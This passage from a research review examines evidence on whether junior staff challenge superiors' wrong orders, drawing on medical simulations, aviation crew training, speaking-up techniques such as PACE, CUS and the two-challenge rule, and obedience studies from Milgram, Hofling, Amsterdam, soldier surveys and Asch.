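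The two trials had similar results under an unfriendly senior, but a friendlier one helped the students far more than the residents. Of the students, 82% questioned the friendlier surgeon and did not cut, compared with 30% of those who were discouraged. Of the residents, 43% did not give the blood under the friendlier senior, compared with 38% in the hierarchical team. The outcomes are not identical, since a resident could avoid giving the blood without questioning the order.

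One possible reason is that the surgeon told each student explicitly that the student's opinion mattered. Sydor and colleagues instead varied the behaviour of a whole team, and a resident might have enjoyed the relaxed atmosphere without taking it as permission to overrule a consultant.

The kind of error probably mattered too. The surgeon had skipped a step that the students had just learned, so a student could assume that he had forgotten it and would welcome the reminder. To treat a life-threatening emergency, the consultant asked for something that the patient had ruled out. This order looks much more deliberate, so residents had no easy way to object by treating it as an oversight. Confusion about the patient's wishes does not explain why residents complied, because the refusal was perfectly clear.

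Differences between students and residents are a less convincing explanation. In the transfusion trial, residents challenged more strongly as they gained experience, which suggests that medical students would challenge less strongly. But students might have less to fear from a surgeon they will not work for, and nobody had told them that he would supervise their next rotation.

The choice of outcome cannot fully explain the trials' different results either. Friedman and colleagues scored how strongly trainees objected, whereas the surgery trial's outcome also required them not to cut. But Sydor and colleagues measured both the objection and the act, and the friendlier team made no clear difference to either. None of the three trials varied the script and the type of error separately, so the explanation remains a guess.

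### Trainees who did object

Junior anaesthetists did better in a British study. In *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, Beament and Mercer (2016) observed how trainees in their first two years responded when a consultant who was working with the researchers made a mistake during an airway emergency. The trainees challenged the mistake effectively, and those with an extra year's experience did so faster. In the best challenges, trainees stated their concern plainly, asked about the consultant's reasoning, and used gestures or other non-verbal cues.

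Beament and Mercer also held focus groups with more senior trainees, who named 22 barriers to challenging a consultant. The researchers sorted these into worries about relationships, doubts about the decision itself, and the balance of risks and benefits. The list is useful mainly for showing what a trainee has to weigh up before speaking. Trainees who face many barriers will evidently not always stay silent, since the juniors in the simulation objected effectively.

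In *A behavioural study of obedience*, 38 of the 59 students (64%) directly challenged the doctor handling the breathing tube. The students were training as respiratory therapists, who manage patients' breathing, or as advanced paramedics. Some who never challenged him still noticed elementary errors. In the first few runs, the actor playing the doctor handled the equipment so badly that one student remarked that the tube looked "like it's the wrong way", but did not go on to challenge him.

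The respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor more often when an actor playing the patient's distressed sister was at the bedside. The researchers had expected her to distract the students and make them more obedient, but she may have drawn their attention to how fast the patient was getting worse. The actors playing the doctor were often dismissive instead of authoritative, which may also have made the doctor easier to challenge.

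A later trial, *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, used a similar scenario in 2022 with respiratory therapy students at two Canadian schools. Students had to make three direct challenges to count as successful. Of 50 students, 37 (74%) did so, but they knew the study was about speaking up. The rate was 95% at one school and 60% at the other. Staff at the first school pointed to an instructor who regularly urged students to challenge authority, though the researchers learned of this only by asking around afterwards.

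Months later, only 19 of the 34 students who returned challenged a doctor who was breaking sterile procedure. In the last breach, the doctor took a line meant for the patient's artery out of a bin and used it. Several silent students had looked straight at the doctor during a breach but said in the debriefing that they had not noticed it, so an observer could easily have mistaken their inattention for deference. Almost all understood why the breach was wrong once somebody pointed it out.

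Deliberate misconduct can be harder to confront than a clinical mistake. *Get Over It* describes a simulation at McGill University in which surgical residents witnessed harassment. The 28 residents whose responses the researchers could analyse were mostly passive, and often reassured the victim instead of confronting the harasser. Nobody had given them a wrong order, so the result is only weak evidence about compliance, but it suggests that recognising bad behaviour is not enough to make a junior intervene.

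### The patient's danger and the junior's hands

A first officer who lets a captain's error pass may die with the captain. This exposure to the same harm is called shared fate, and trainee doctors lack it. The patient bears most of the risk if a resident stays silent, but a resident who objects risks a bad reference or a miserable rotation. One of Garber's residents worried that a poor evaluation would affect their chances of getting a job.

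None of these experiments compared juniors who shared the danger with juniors who did not, so they cannot show how much sharing the danger affects whether juniors challenge an order. The cockpit cases show that juniors sometimes fail to challenge a senior even when their own lives are at risk. Still, an approver who authorises force against someone far away is more like the resident than the first officer, because a wrong order endangers someone else.

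The resident who had to connect the blood and the medical student who had to make the cut could refuse by not acting, as an approver can. In the obstetric and breathing-tube simulations, the junior had to interrupt the senior's mistake or get somebody else to do it.

Refusal was uncommon in the transfusion trial, even though residents could refuse by doing nothing. They could not veto the transfusion, but a refusal would have forced the consultant to connect the bag personally or find someone else to do it, which might have given the patient a little more time.

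Some of Garber's residents looked for a way around the supervisor. One said that in real life the nurse in charge would have been available to turn to. Another said, "I couldn't watch a baby die," and was ready to start moving the patient to the operating theatre and let the supervisor decide whether to call in a second senior doctor.

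## Does training in how to challenge change behaviour?

Training can change behaviour, at least in a simulator. Anaesthesia residents who learned how to challenge a supervisor did better in a staged emergency than residents who learned only general teamwork. But neither a workshop for practising anaesthetists nor virtual practice for respiratory therapy students had a detectable effect. There is very little evidence on whether training stops harmful decisions in real work.

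### What juniors learn to say

Most courses teach some form of graded assertiveness, a sequence of increasingly direct objections that ends with the junior telling the senior to stop or taking over. The junior can begin politely, which lets the senior correct a slip without embarrassment, and become firmer if that fails.

One such sequence is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. LITFL's *Speaking Up*, a guide on a medical education website, gives a typical opening for each step, such as "Do you know that…?" for the probe. The flight engineer on United 173 might have used PACE like this when the captain proposed another fifteen minutes in the air:

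- Probe: "Do you know that fifteen minutes will burn 3,300 pounds?"
- Alert: "I think that will leave us with less than eight minutes of fuel."
- Challenge: "If we wait that long, we may not reach the runway."
- Emergency: "Stop the checks. Turn for the airport now."

His actual warning, that fifteen minutes would run them low on fuel, was roughly an alert. He never reached the next step.

A probe can be enough if the senior has made a slip. The shipping news site gCaptain describes a ship's pilot who ordered the rudder to starboard as the channel curved to port. The third officer pointed out which way the channel went and asked, "why are you using starboard rudder?" The pilot looked out of the window, reversed the order and thanked the officer.

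That worked because the officer gave the pilot the fact he needed. The anaesthetist Marjorie Stiegler, writing on KevinMD (2013), recalls asking a surgeon "How's it going?" when she wanted to know whether he had stopped a patient's bleeding. He answered, "At least another hour." When she asked directly about bleeding, the surgeons looked and found an instrument blocking blood from returning to the heart.

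CUS stands for concerned, uncomfortable and safety issue. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) promotes it to hospitals, and AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* compares the three phrases to "danger" or "caution" on a sign. The phrases work only if the whole team recognises them.

In a role-play script from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon notices a patient's blood pressure falling and tells the anaesthetist, "I am concerned about the blood pressure." The anaesthetist says it is fine. The surgeon says, "I'm really uncomfortable", announces a halt to the operation and offers to call for help, but the anaesthetist dismisses this too. The surgeon then says, "This is a safety issue," and asks for a second anaesthetist. The script gives trainees useful practice in responding to a rebuff, but a resident who copied it would be in a weaker position than the surgeon, who can stop operating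 and need not fear the anaesthetist's opinion.

Under the two-challenge rule, a junior objects twice and, if that fails, takes some other action. In LITFL's example, a resident's senior plans a spinal anaesthetic for a patient with too few platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. The resident describes the plan, gives the platelet count and the usual minimum, and asks, "Can you clarify your view?" If the answer makes no sense, the resident says, "I think it's unsafe and we should do a general anaesthetic," and again asks for the senior's opinion. If that fails, the resident gets help.

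### Taking over or calling for help

The last step of the two-challenge rule was originally stronger. The US Army aviation manual, as KevinMD quotes it, allows one crew member to "automatically assume the duties of another" who fails to respond to two consecutive challenges. For example, if the pilot at the controls is confused or fixated and ignores two questions about the aircraft's position, the other pilot takes over the controls.

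Hospitals mostly replaced the takeover with a call for help. Stiegler notes that doctors disagree about whether a trainee should ever take over from a supervisor, and suggests finding another senior person instead. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* says the challenger should go to a supervisor, then up the chain of command. It also says anyone who discovers an essential safety breach should be able to "stop the line", or halt the procedure. The anaesthetist Oren Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, likewise says the rule lets anyone in healthcare impose a "hard stop".

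The two versions also apply in different situations. The Army rule covers a pilot who does not respond, so it would not have helped the Empire Airlines first officer, whose captain said no when she asked about going around. AHRQ's version applies whenever the reply fails to ease the concern, including when a senior has heard the objection and means to continue. Hospital staff can therefore use the rule to challenge a deliberate order, but unless they can physically stop the procedure, they depend on someone more senior to overrule the order.

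### Practice and feedback

Persuading people that they should speak up does not seem to be enough to make them do it. In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996) compared attitude training with skills training in 60 college students. Both kinds of training improved the students' attitudes to assertiveness in a team, but the students needed practice and feedback before their behaviour changed.

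The result fits the other two studies in the same paper. One, of 149 students, found several distinct kinds of assertiveness, only some of which were related to performance in a team task. The other, of 225 business students, found that how closely people's ratings of their own assertiveness matched their teammates' ratings depended on whether the questions were about friends, strangers or work. Someone who is assertive with strangers may therefore still not challenge a captain.

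However, the researchers defined assertiveness broadly. According to a summary of the research from the American Institutes for Research, their definition included offering solutions and asking for help as well as stating and maintaining an opinion. The training result is good evidence that assertiveness at work is partly a skill, but weaker evidence about confronting a superior. Organisations keep using lectures, according to the summary, because they are cheap and because many of the people who have to give the training are uncomfortable running role-plays.

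A Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed at Houston in February 1996 after the captain rejected the first officer's request to go around and the first officer did not challenge him. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB then wanted airlines to give pilots practice in making clear challenges and to promise that appropriate questioning would have no negative repercussions. Role-play cannot provide that assurance, so a first officer who knows what to say may still keep quiet to protect their career.

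### Residents who learned to challenge

The best-known medical trial of the two-challenge rule had a favourable but modest result. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that training by Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) improved how anaesthesia residents spoke up in simulations. The trainers had told the residents that they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores as a result. That warning makes the improvement less impressive, because residents get no such notice before a consultant makes a mistake in real practice.

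In a later trial, reported in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) taught some anaesthesia residents specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave others only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. Because both groups had received training, extra attention from instructors is unlikely to explain the difference. The teaching was short, according to Anesthesiology News' *Assertiveness Training Can Up Likelihood of Crisis Intervention* (2016), so a hospital could plausibly fit it into a residency.

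This is the most relevant favourable result for a low-ranking approver because it concerns juniors and a superior's decision. But the study tested them in a simulator, where a supervisor could not punish anyone for objecting.

### A workshop with no detectable effect

Daniel Raemer, one of Pian-Smith's co-authors, also led a trial with experienced doctors. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) describes a 50-minute workshop for 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five attended it before a simulated operation and the other 36 afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave participants a reason to speak up. The two groups did not differ significantly in speaking up in any of the three events.

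Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for this result, because the workshop and the simulation were parts of the same course. With about 35 doctors in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 30 percentage points or more, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. But it would probably have detected a large change in the doctors' behaviour.

Participants often failed to challenge people who had no authority over them. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist, and that participants were less likely to speak up to the nurse. A steep gradient therefore cannot fully explain their silence. The reasons participants most often gave for staying silent were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of other staff, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and expected repercussions. They said that familiarity also made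 speaking up easier, as did having a set form of words and getting a second opinion.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe conclude that deeply rooted habits are hard to change through teaching alone. Residents may have fewer habits to unlearn, which could explain why Friedman's team had more success. Still, a trial with junior doctors in a Singapore emergency department also found no clear effect. Nine of the 12 doctors trained in CRM and conflict resolution (75%) challenged a senior's wrong instructions, compared with nine of the 13 without the training (69%). With so few doctors, the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the training works.

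### Two schools in Alberta

The two-school Canadian trial of respiratory therapy students tested a cheaper form of practice. All the students learned CUS in class. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of them to an on-screen simulation in which they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat an asthma patient properly. These students could repeat the simulation as often as they liked.

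About two weeks later, each student faced the doctor who kept trying to insert a breathing tube. Success meant making three direct challenges. Of the students who had practised on screen, 18 of 23 succeeded, compared with 19 of the 27 who had not, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The on-screen practice may have affected the students' wording. Seventeen students who had practised used at least one CUS phrase, compared with 13 in the slightly larger control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The paper also reports that students who used CUS were significantly more likely to succeed, but its own counts do not support this. Of the 37 successful students, 27 (73%) used a CUS phrase, compared with 8 of the 13 unsuccessful ones (62%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

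The phrases had almost disappeared by the second simulation, held months later, in which a doctor broke sterile procedure. Only three of the 34 returning students (9%) used any part of CUS. Yet 19 challenged the doctor successfully, so at least 16 of them did so in their own words. The researchers suggest that students had either forgotten CUS or thought it better suited to an emergency.

The students' persistence lasted longer than their use of the phrases, though it also declined. Of the 25 returning students who had succeeded in the first simulation, 16 succeeded in the second. The second situation was less urgent and its errors were easier to miss, so the drop does not show how much the students had forgotten.

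Which school students attended made far more difference than the on-screen practice. At the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology, 19 of 20 students succeeded in the first simulation, compared with 18 of 30 at the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology. The southern students also challenged the doctor about 19 seconds sooner. Months later, after both groups had worked in hospitals, 10 of 12 southern students and 9 of 22 northern students succeeded.

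The researchers tentatively credit the southern school's champion of speaking up, who had coached students in it from the start of their programme. On this account, challenging a superior is an advanced skill, like inserting a breathing tube, that takes close, prolonged coaching to learn.

That is plausible, and it agrees with Smith-Jentsch and colleagues' finding about practice and feedback. But nobody randomly assigned students to schools, and the schools could also differ in admissions, other teaching or atmosphere. Some southern students also took the second test in pairs, which may have made it easier to object, although this cannot explain the gap in the first test. A proper trial would assign coaches to some schools and not to others.

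### Errors that students did not see

Knowing what to say does not help someone who has not noticed a problem, and several students who stayed silent said they had missed the breaches of sterile procedure. They had to check a ventilator while the doctor worked. Only five students objected to the doctor's unclean gloves and six to the non-sterile pad where the doctor put the line, while 15 objected when the doctor took the line back out of the bin.

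Some students took part in a breach without noticing it, for example when the doctor asked them to adjust the pad. The researchers attribute this partly to inattentional blindness, in which people focused on one task fail to see something unexpected in plain view.

Some students may have found it less embarrassing to say they had missed the error than to admit they had kept quiet. But the students knew the study was about speaking up, so they had good reason to object if they saw something wrong. If the researchers are right, teaching juniors what to check would sometimes prevent more harm than teaching them how to object.

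### Attitudes, wording and the act itself

Much of the evidence for training is self-reported. O'Donovan and McAuliffe found 14 healthcare programmes, few of which used objective measures. In one, 78% of participants said afterwards that they were better able to question people in authority. In another, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing times they had struggled to be assertive as interns. Trained interns were more positive about speaking up to seniors than those not yet trained, but their observed behaviour did not significantly improve.

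Studies of wider training in teamwork and communication have the same weakness. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026) separates what staff learned from how they behaved and what happened to patients. Knowledge of teamwork improved significantly, but seven of the eight studies behind this finding compared staff before and after training with no control group, often using self-report questionnaires.

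The best pooled evidence that training can change behaviour comes from studies of nurses. In *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors*, Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) reviewed 11 studies and combined nine of them, with 804 participants. Trained nurses and nursing students scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on speaking-up behaviour than control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant did better than about 72% of the control group. The margin of error is wide, and at its lower end the figure would be 56%.

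Chen and colleagues also found that the rate of speaking up rose from 38% before training to 78% afterwards. That figure is less reliable because people can improve just by taking a similar test twice. Another review, *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022), found only limited evidence that training changes behaviour or improves safety.

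Even a trial that observes behaviour may not measure whether a challenge stops the action being challenged. In one trial of teaching trainees to challenge a superior, the main measure was each trainee's best response out of six opportunities, according to its registration (Syfrah, 2018). The top mark was for trying to take over, but a trainee could still earn a high mark by making one excellent objection and giving in the other five times. The Alberta students faced a harder test because they had to persist. But the doctor in the sterile-procedure simulation was scripted to stop after the third challenge, and a real doctor might have carried on.

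Some reports describe juniors using these methods with real patients. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, a mentor in the Indian state of Bihar said nurses were using the two-challenge rule with doctors. In one example, a nurse objected that a diuretic alone would not prevent a pregnant woman's convulsions. The mentor did not say how often nurses did this or how the doctors responded.

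Training juniors also doesn't change how seniors behave. The surgeon who told medical students that their opinion was important got most of them to object without teaching them any phrases, and captains may have become better listeners after airlines introduced CRM. Hospitals could therefore get more from training consultants to invite objections than from training juniors, although no trial cited here compared the two approaches.

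### A clear objection that failed

*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at a US hospital in which better wording would probably not have changed the outcome. A cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug, to a patient whose heart tracing showed that it was dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and objected emphatically. The cardiologist insisted, and the patient received the drug and then developed a life-threatening abnormal rhythm.

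The hospital's reviewers blamed the lack of a clear way for nurses to take their concern to someone else immediately. In response, the hospital drew up a list of senior people whom staff could call, which gives them a name and phone number for the last step of the two-challenge rule. Of 89 survey respondents who had needed to escalate a concern, 48 said they had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact.

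About a year after the list came into use, the researchers began surveying staff about it. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and they may have been unusually interested in safety. Of the 128 respondents, 34 said they had used the list, but nearly half were unsure how to use it. Two mentioned possible retaliation. The researchers did not record how often a call led anyone to stop or change an order.

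## Do people refuse as often as they say they would?

No. Most people who read about an order to harm somebody say that they, or people in general, would refuse it. When researchers have actually given such orders, most people have usually complied. Anyone who judges a training course by how staff say they would behave will therefore tend to overrate it. Three experiments measured both predicted and actual refusal:

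| The order | Predicted refusal | Actual refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Give a stranger electric shocks of up to 450 volts | 99% | 35% (14 of 40) |
| Give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug | 94% (31 of 33) | 5% (1 of 22) |
| Persuade fellow students to join a harmful study | 96% (refuse or report it) | 23% (35 of 149) |

None of the people who made predictions received the order, so the table does not show individuals acting against their own predictions. But the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

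### Electric shocks at Yale

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963) told 40 men from the New Haven area that they were taking part in a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher tested him on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, although the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand.

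At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no more sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused after the fourth could leave. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and the men knew they would keep their $4.50 fee whatever happened.

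All 40 men went to at least 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 continued to 450. Some of those 26 objected. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it," but he obeyed to the end.

Milgram described his experiment in detail to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average they expected 1.2 of the 100 to reach the last switch, 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student expected three. Psychiatrists also underestimated obedience in a version in which the learner demanded to be freed at 150 volts. They expected about one person in a thousand to reach the last switch, but 25 of 40 did, according to Milgram's later essay *The Perils of Obedience*. Even observers who knew the procedure and watched through a one-way mirror underestimated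 how far participants would go.

Learning about Milgram's result does not seem to help people predict their own behaviour. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, had 414 adults read a gripping first-person account of the experiment. The Jerusalem Post reports that, on average, these readers expected to stop at about the seventh switch and thought the average person would stop at about the twelfth. Nobody in the 1963 experiment stopped before the twentieth. The researchers had told half the readers that 65% of Milgram's participants obeyed fully, and those readers expected more obedience from the average person but not significantly more from themselves.

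### A telephone order on a hospital ward

In the 1960s, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested 22 nurses who did not know they were in an experiment. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse on night duty and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, hospital rules did not allow drug orders by telephone, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

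At another hospital, 33 student and graduate nurses read about the situation, and 31 said they would refuse. But about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, an error that would have been much harder to miss in a written description. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused.

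Rank and Jacobson got almost the opposite result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. The other 16 (89%) did not, which is close to the 94% of Hofling's questionnaire group who had said they would refuse. Nurses may therefore behave much as they predict when they know the drug and can ask somebody. However, Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the freedom to consult all at once, so their experiment cannot show which change mattered.

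In a more recent simulation, half of 48 pediatric resuscitation teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order. This falls between the earlier results of 95% and 11%, so neither is a safe guess at how often hospital staff comply.

### Refusing or reporting in Amsterdam

Milgram's participants could only continue or stop. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) added a third option, reporting the experimenter. At VU University Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students to name some fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation in Rome, in which all six participants had panicked and the researchers had ignored two who asked to stop. He wanted to repeat it on students and asked each participant to write to the people they had named, urging them to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic and leave out the harmful effects.

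The experimenter gave the students three minutes alone to think. He then took them to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee, and left them there for seven minutes. Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message and did not report the study, 21 refused, and 14 reported the study.

Another 138 students read a detailed description of the same situation. Only 4% said they would comply, while 32% said they would refuse and 65% said they would report the study. They expected 19% of their peers to comply.

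Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had also written the message. They challenged the experimenter's plan but still complied with it, and if the committee had been slow to act, their friends would have received the invitation anyway. In all, 123 of the 149 students (83%) wrote the message.

The mailbox may explain part of the gap in reporting, because a written description draws attention to it, whereas students in the room may not have realised what they could do with it. The mailbox cannot explain why so few refused, because the researchers had told everyone they could withdraw without penalty.

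### Why the predictions are wrong

The gap between predicted and actual refusals does not depend on a request escalating in small steps. Hofling's nurses and the Amsterdam students each received a single request, and predictions about them were at least as far off as predictions about Milgram's participants. Small steps may still add to obedience. A participant in Milgram's experiment who had just given 285 volts had to decide only whether to give 15 more, and stopping meant admitting that 285 was probably wrong too. One explanation for the gap in that experiment is that people who imagine it think about the last switch and overlook the steps that lead to it.

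Refusing is also easier on paper, where no superior is waiting for an answer. A nurse who refused had to deal with an angry doctor. Milgram's participants and the Amsterdam students had little to lose except the experimenter's approval, yet most of them complied. Giving an approver time and privacy may help, but few of the Amsterdam students refused even though they had ten minutes alone.

People also imagine being sure that the order is wrong, because the description usually makes that obvious. Milgram's participants had a few minutes to decide whether a scientist at a respected university, who said the shocks would do no permanent damage, knew something they didn't. But people can obey even when they are sure of the facts. Most of the Canadian anaesthesia residents gave blood to a patient who they knew had refused it.

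Finally, people flatter themselves when they predict their own behavior. The Amsterdam students expected more resistance from themselves than from others, as did Mazzocco and Reitler's readers, and Zdunek (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier research. Self-flattery cannot explain the Yale students' forecast, though, because they were predicting what other people would do.

### What Milgram's result means

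Later experiments have also found high obedience. In the psychologist Jerry Burger's partial replication of Milgram's experiment, discussed in Econlib (2017), 70% of participants in the basic version were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. Burger stopped every session at 150 volts to spare participants the worst of the stress, so he could not find out how many would have reached 450 volts. On a French television game show with a similar set-up, 80% of contestants gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

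Researchers disagree more about why people obeyed. The historian Gina Perry argues that many of Milgram's participants saw through the deception. She and her colleagues examined 656 questionnaires that participants filled in after the experiments. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that participants who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Perry and colleagues, reports that participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average in 18 of 23 variations of the experiment.

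If Perry is right, the 65% figure overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger on command. But participants stated their beliefs afterwards, and a man who had just gone up to 450 volts had good reason to say he never thought the shocks were real. Men in the 1963 experiment rated the last shocks as extremely painful, and many sweated and trembled while giving them. According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, many participants also tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, which they would have had little reason to do if they were sure he was acting.

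Perry also points out that 56% of all participants defied the experimenter at some point. Obedience was 65% in the first experiment, but the total includes variations that produced much more defiance, such as one in which fellow teachers rebelled. In *Meta-Milgram*, Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry stress that obedience varied strikingly between the 23 conditions.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants went on because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, not because they were simply obeying orders. They call this engaged followership. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged the experiment with professional actors, who played characters they had developed themselves. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Almost every actor who was told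 "you have no other choice", the reply that sounds most like an order, refused to continue.

That last result is weaker than it seems, because the experimenter used the fourth reply only on people who had already resisted the first three. They might have stopped whatever he said next.

Engaged followership has some support from an experiment with real shocks. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, asked participants why they had obeyed orders to shock another person, and 31 of 70 answers mentioned helping science. Others said that the pain was tolerable or that following orders was normal. A newer experiment, *The effect of experimenter identification on disobedience* (2026), links refusal to how responsible people felt and to their attitudes towards authority, and concludes that identification with the experimenter alone does not explain refusal.

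Recordings of Milgram's sessions also cast doubt on participants' devotion to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 of them. Fully obedient participants broke the rules of the memory test in 48% of their shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Participants who later quit broke the rules in 31% of theirs. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the obedient participants were trapped in a coercive situation, not willingly serving research. Timing may explain part of the difference, because rule-breaking rose as the learner's protests grew, and those who quit missed some of that phase.

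Interviews straight after the sessions suggest a simpler motive. Many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and few said they were committed to his goals. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, count this trust as a form of identification. It resembles the trust of the nurses who assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, and of the Empire Airlines first officer who assumed her captain had a good reason. An approver who trusts the people behind a recommendation could consent for the same reason, without feeling any pressure to obey.

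### What serving soldiers say they would do

Researchers cannot order soldiers to commit a war crime to see who refuses, so they ask soldiers what they would do. In June 2025, the political scientist Charli Carpenter and her doctoral student Geraldine Santoso surveyed 818 active-duty US troops. In The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), they report that 9% said they would "obey any order" and another 11% didn't know or had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025), where Carpenter works, describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to disobey some orders. When asked to describe such an order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

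Far fewer committed to refusing a particular order. The survey asked which actions were so obviously unlawful that respondents would have to disobey. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) reports that 45% chose shooting unarmed civilians, 43% starving a civilian population, 37% torturing prisoners and 35% firebombing a city. Troops who did not choose an action might still refuse to carry it out, so these figures may understate how many would.

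Troops also answered a direct question about whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Of those who saw this question first, 69% said they would, compared with 56% of those who had already answered questions about the duty to disobey. These answers were very different from those of the students and nurses, nearly all of whom predicted refusal. The troops may know themselves better, since obeying orders is their job, or many may not regard such a bombing as unlawful.

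The order of the questions changed the result by 13 percentage points. In a separate comparison, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 points. If a few lines in a questionnaire can change answers this much, a commander who insists an order is lawful could presumably make troops less willing to disobey.

Oberfield (2026), in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, asked US servicemembers how they would respond to anti-democratic orders from a president. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from members of both parties in Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect.

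In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter writes that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question." Her survey can show which orders troops find most objectionable and what changes their minds, but it cannot predict how many would refuse. If soldiers overestimate their willingness to refuse, as the students and nurses did, fewer would refuse than say they would. That is a guess, because nobody has compared these soldiers' answers with their conduct.

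Soldiers can also see from the survey questions what is wrong with the order. A real order is unlikely to contain the words "unarmed civilians". It may only give a location and describe the people there as fighters, so the soldier would have to discover the mistake, as Hofling's nurses had to notice the dose on the label.

Some of the ways the troops planned to disobey would not stop the act either. Some said they would confront their superiors, but others imagined creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". A soldier who falls ill avoids carrying out the order, but a commander with other soldiers can give it to one of them.

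## How much difference does one dissenting colleague make?

One dissenting colleague can make a large difference, but does not always. In an experiment on group pressure, a single ally cut people's errors by about three-quarters. Most of Milgram's participants defied the experimenter after two peers had done so, but in a later experiment with only one refusing peer, participants obeyed almost as often as they did alone. Having a second nurse check a drug seems to help little if the first nurse has already told her what to expect.

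### Matching lines in a group

Before Milgram studied orders from an authority, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied pressure from equals. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he showed two cards to groups of seven to nine male students. One card had a single line. The other had three, one the same length and two that differed from it by at least three-quarters of an inch. The students called out in seating order which line matched. All but one were confederates, who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The only real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of the others before his turn.

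People who match lines by length without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students Asch tested gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did. Among those who often yielded, some quickly decided that they must be wrong. Others suspected that the group was just following the first speaker but still gave the group's answer.

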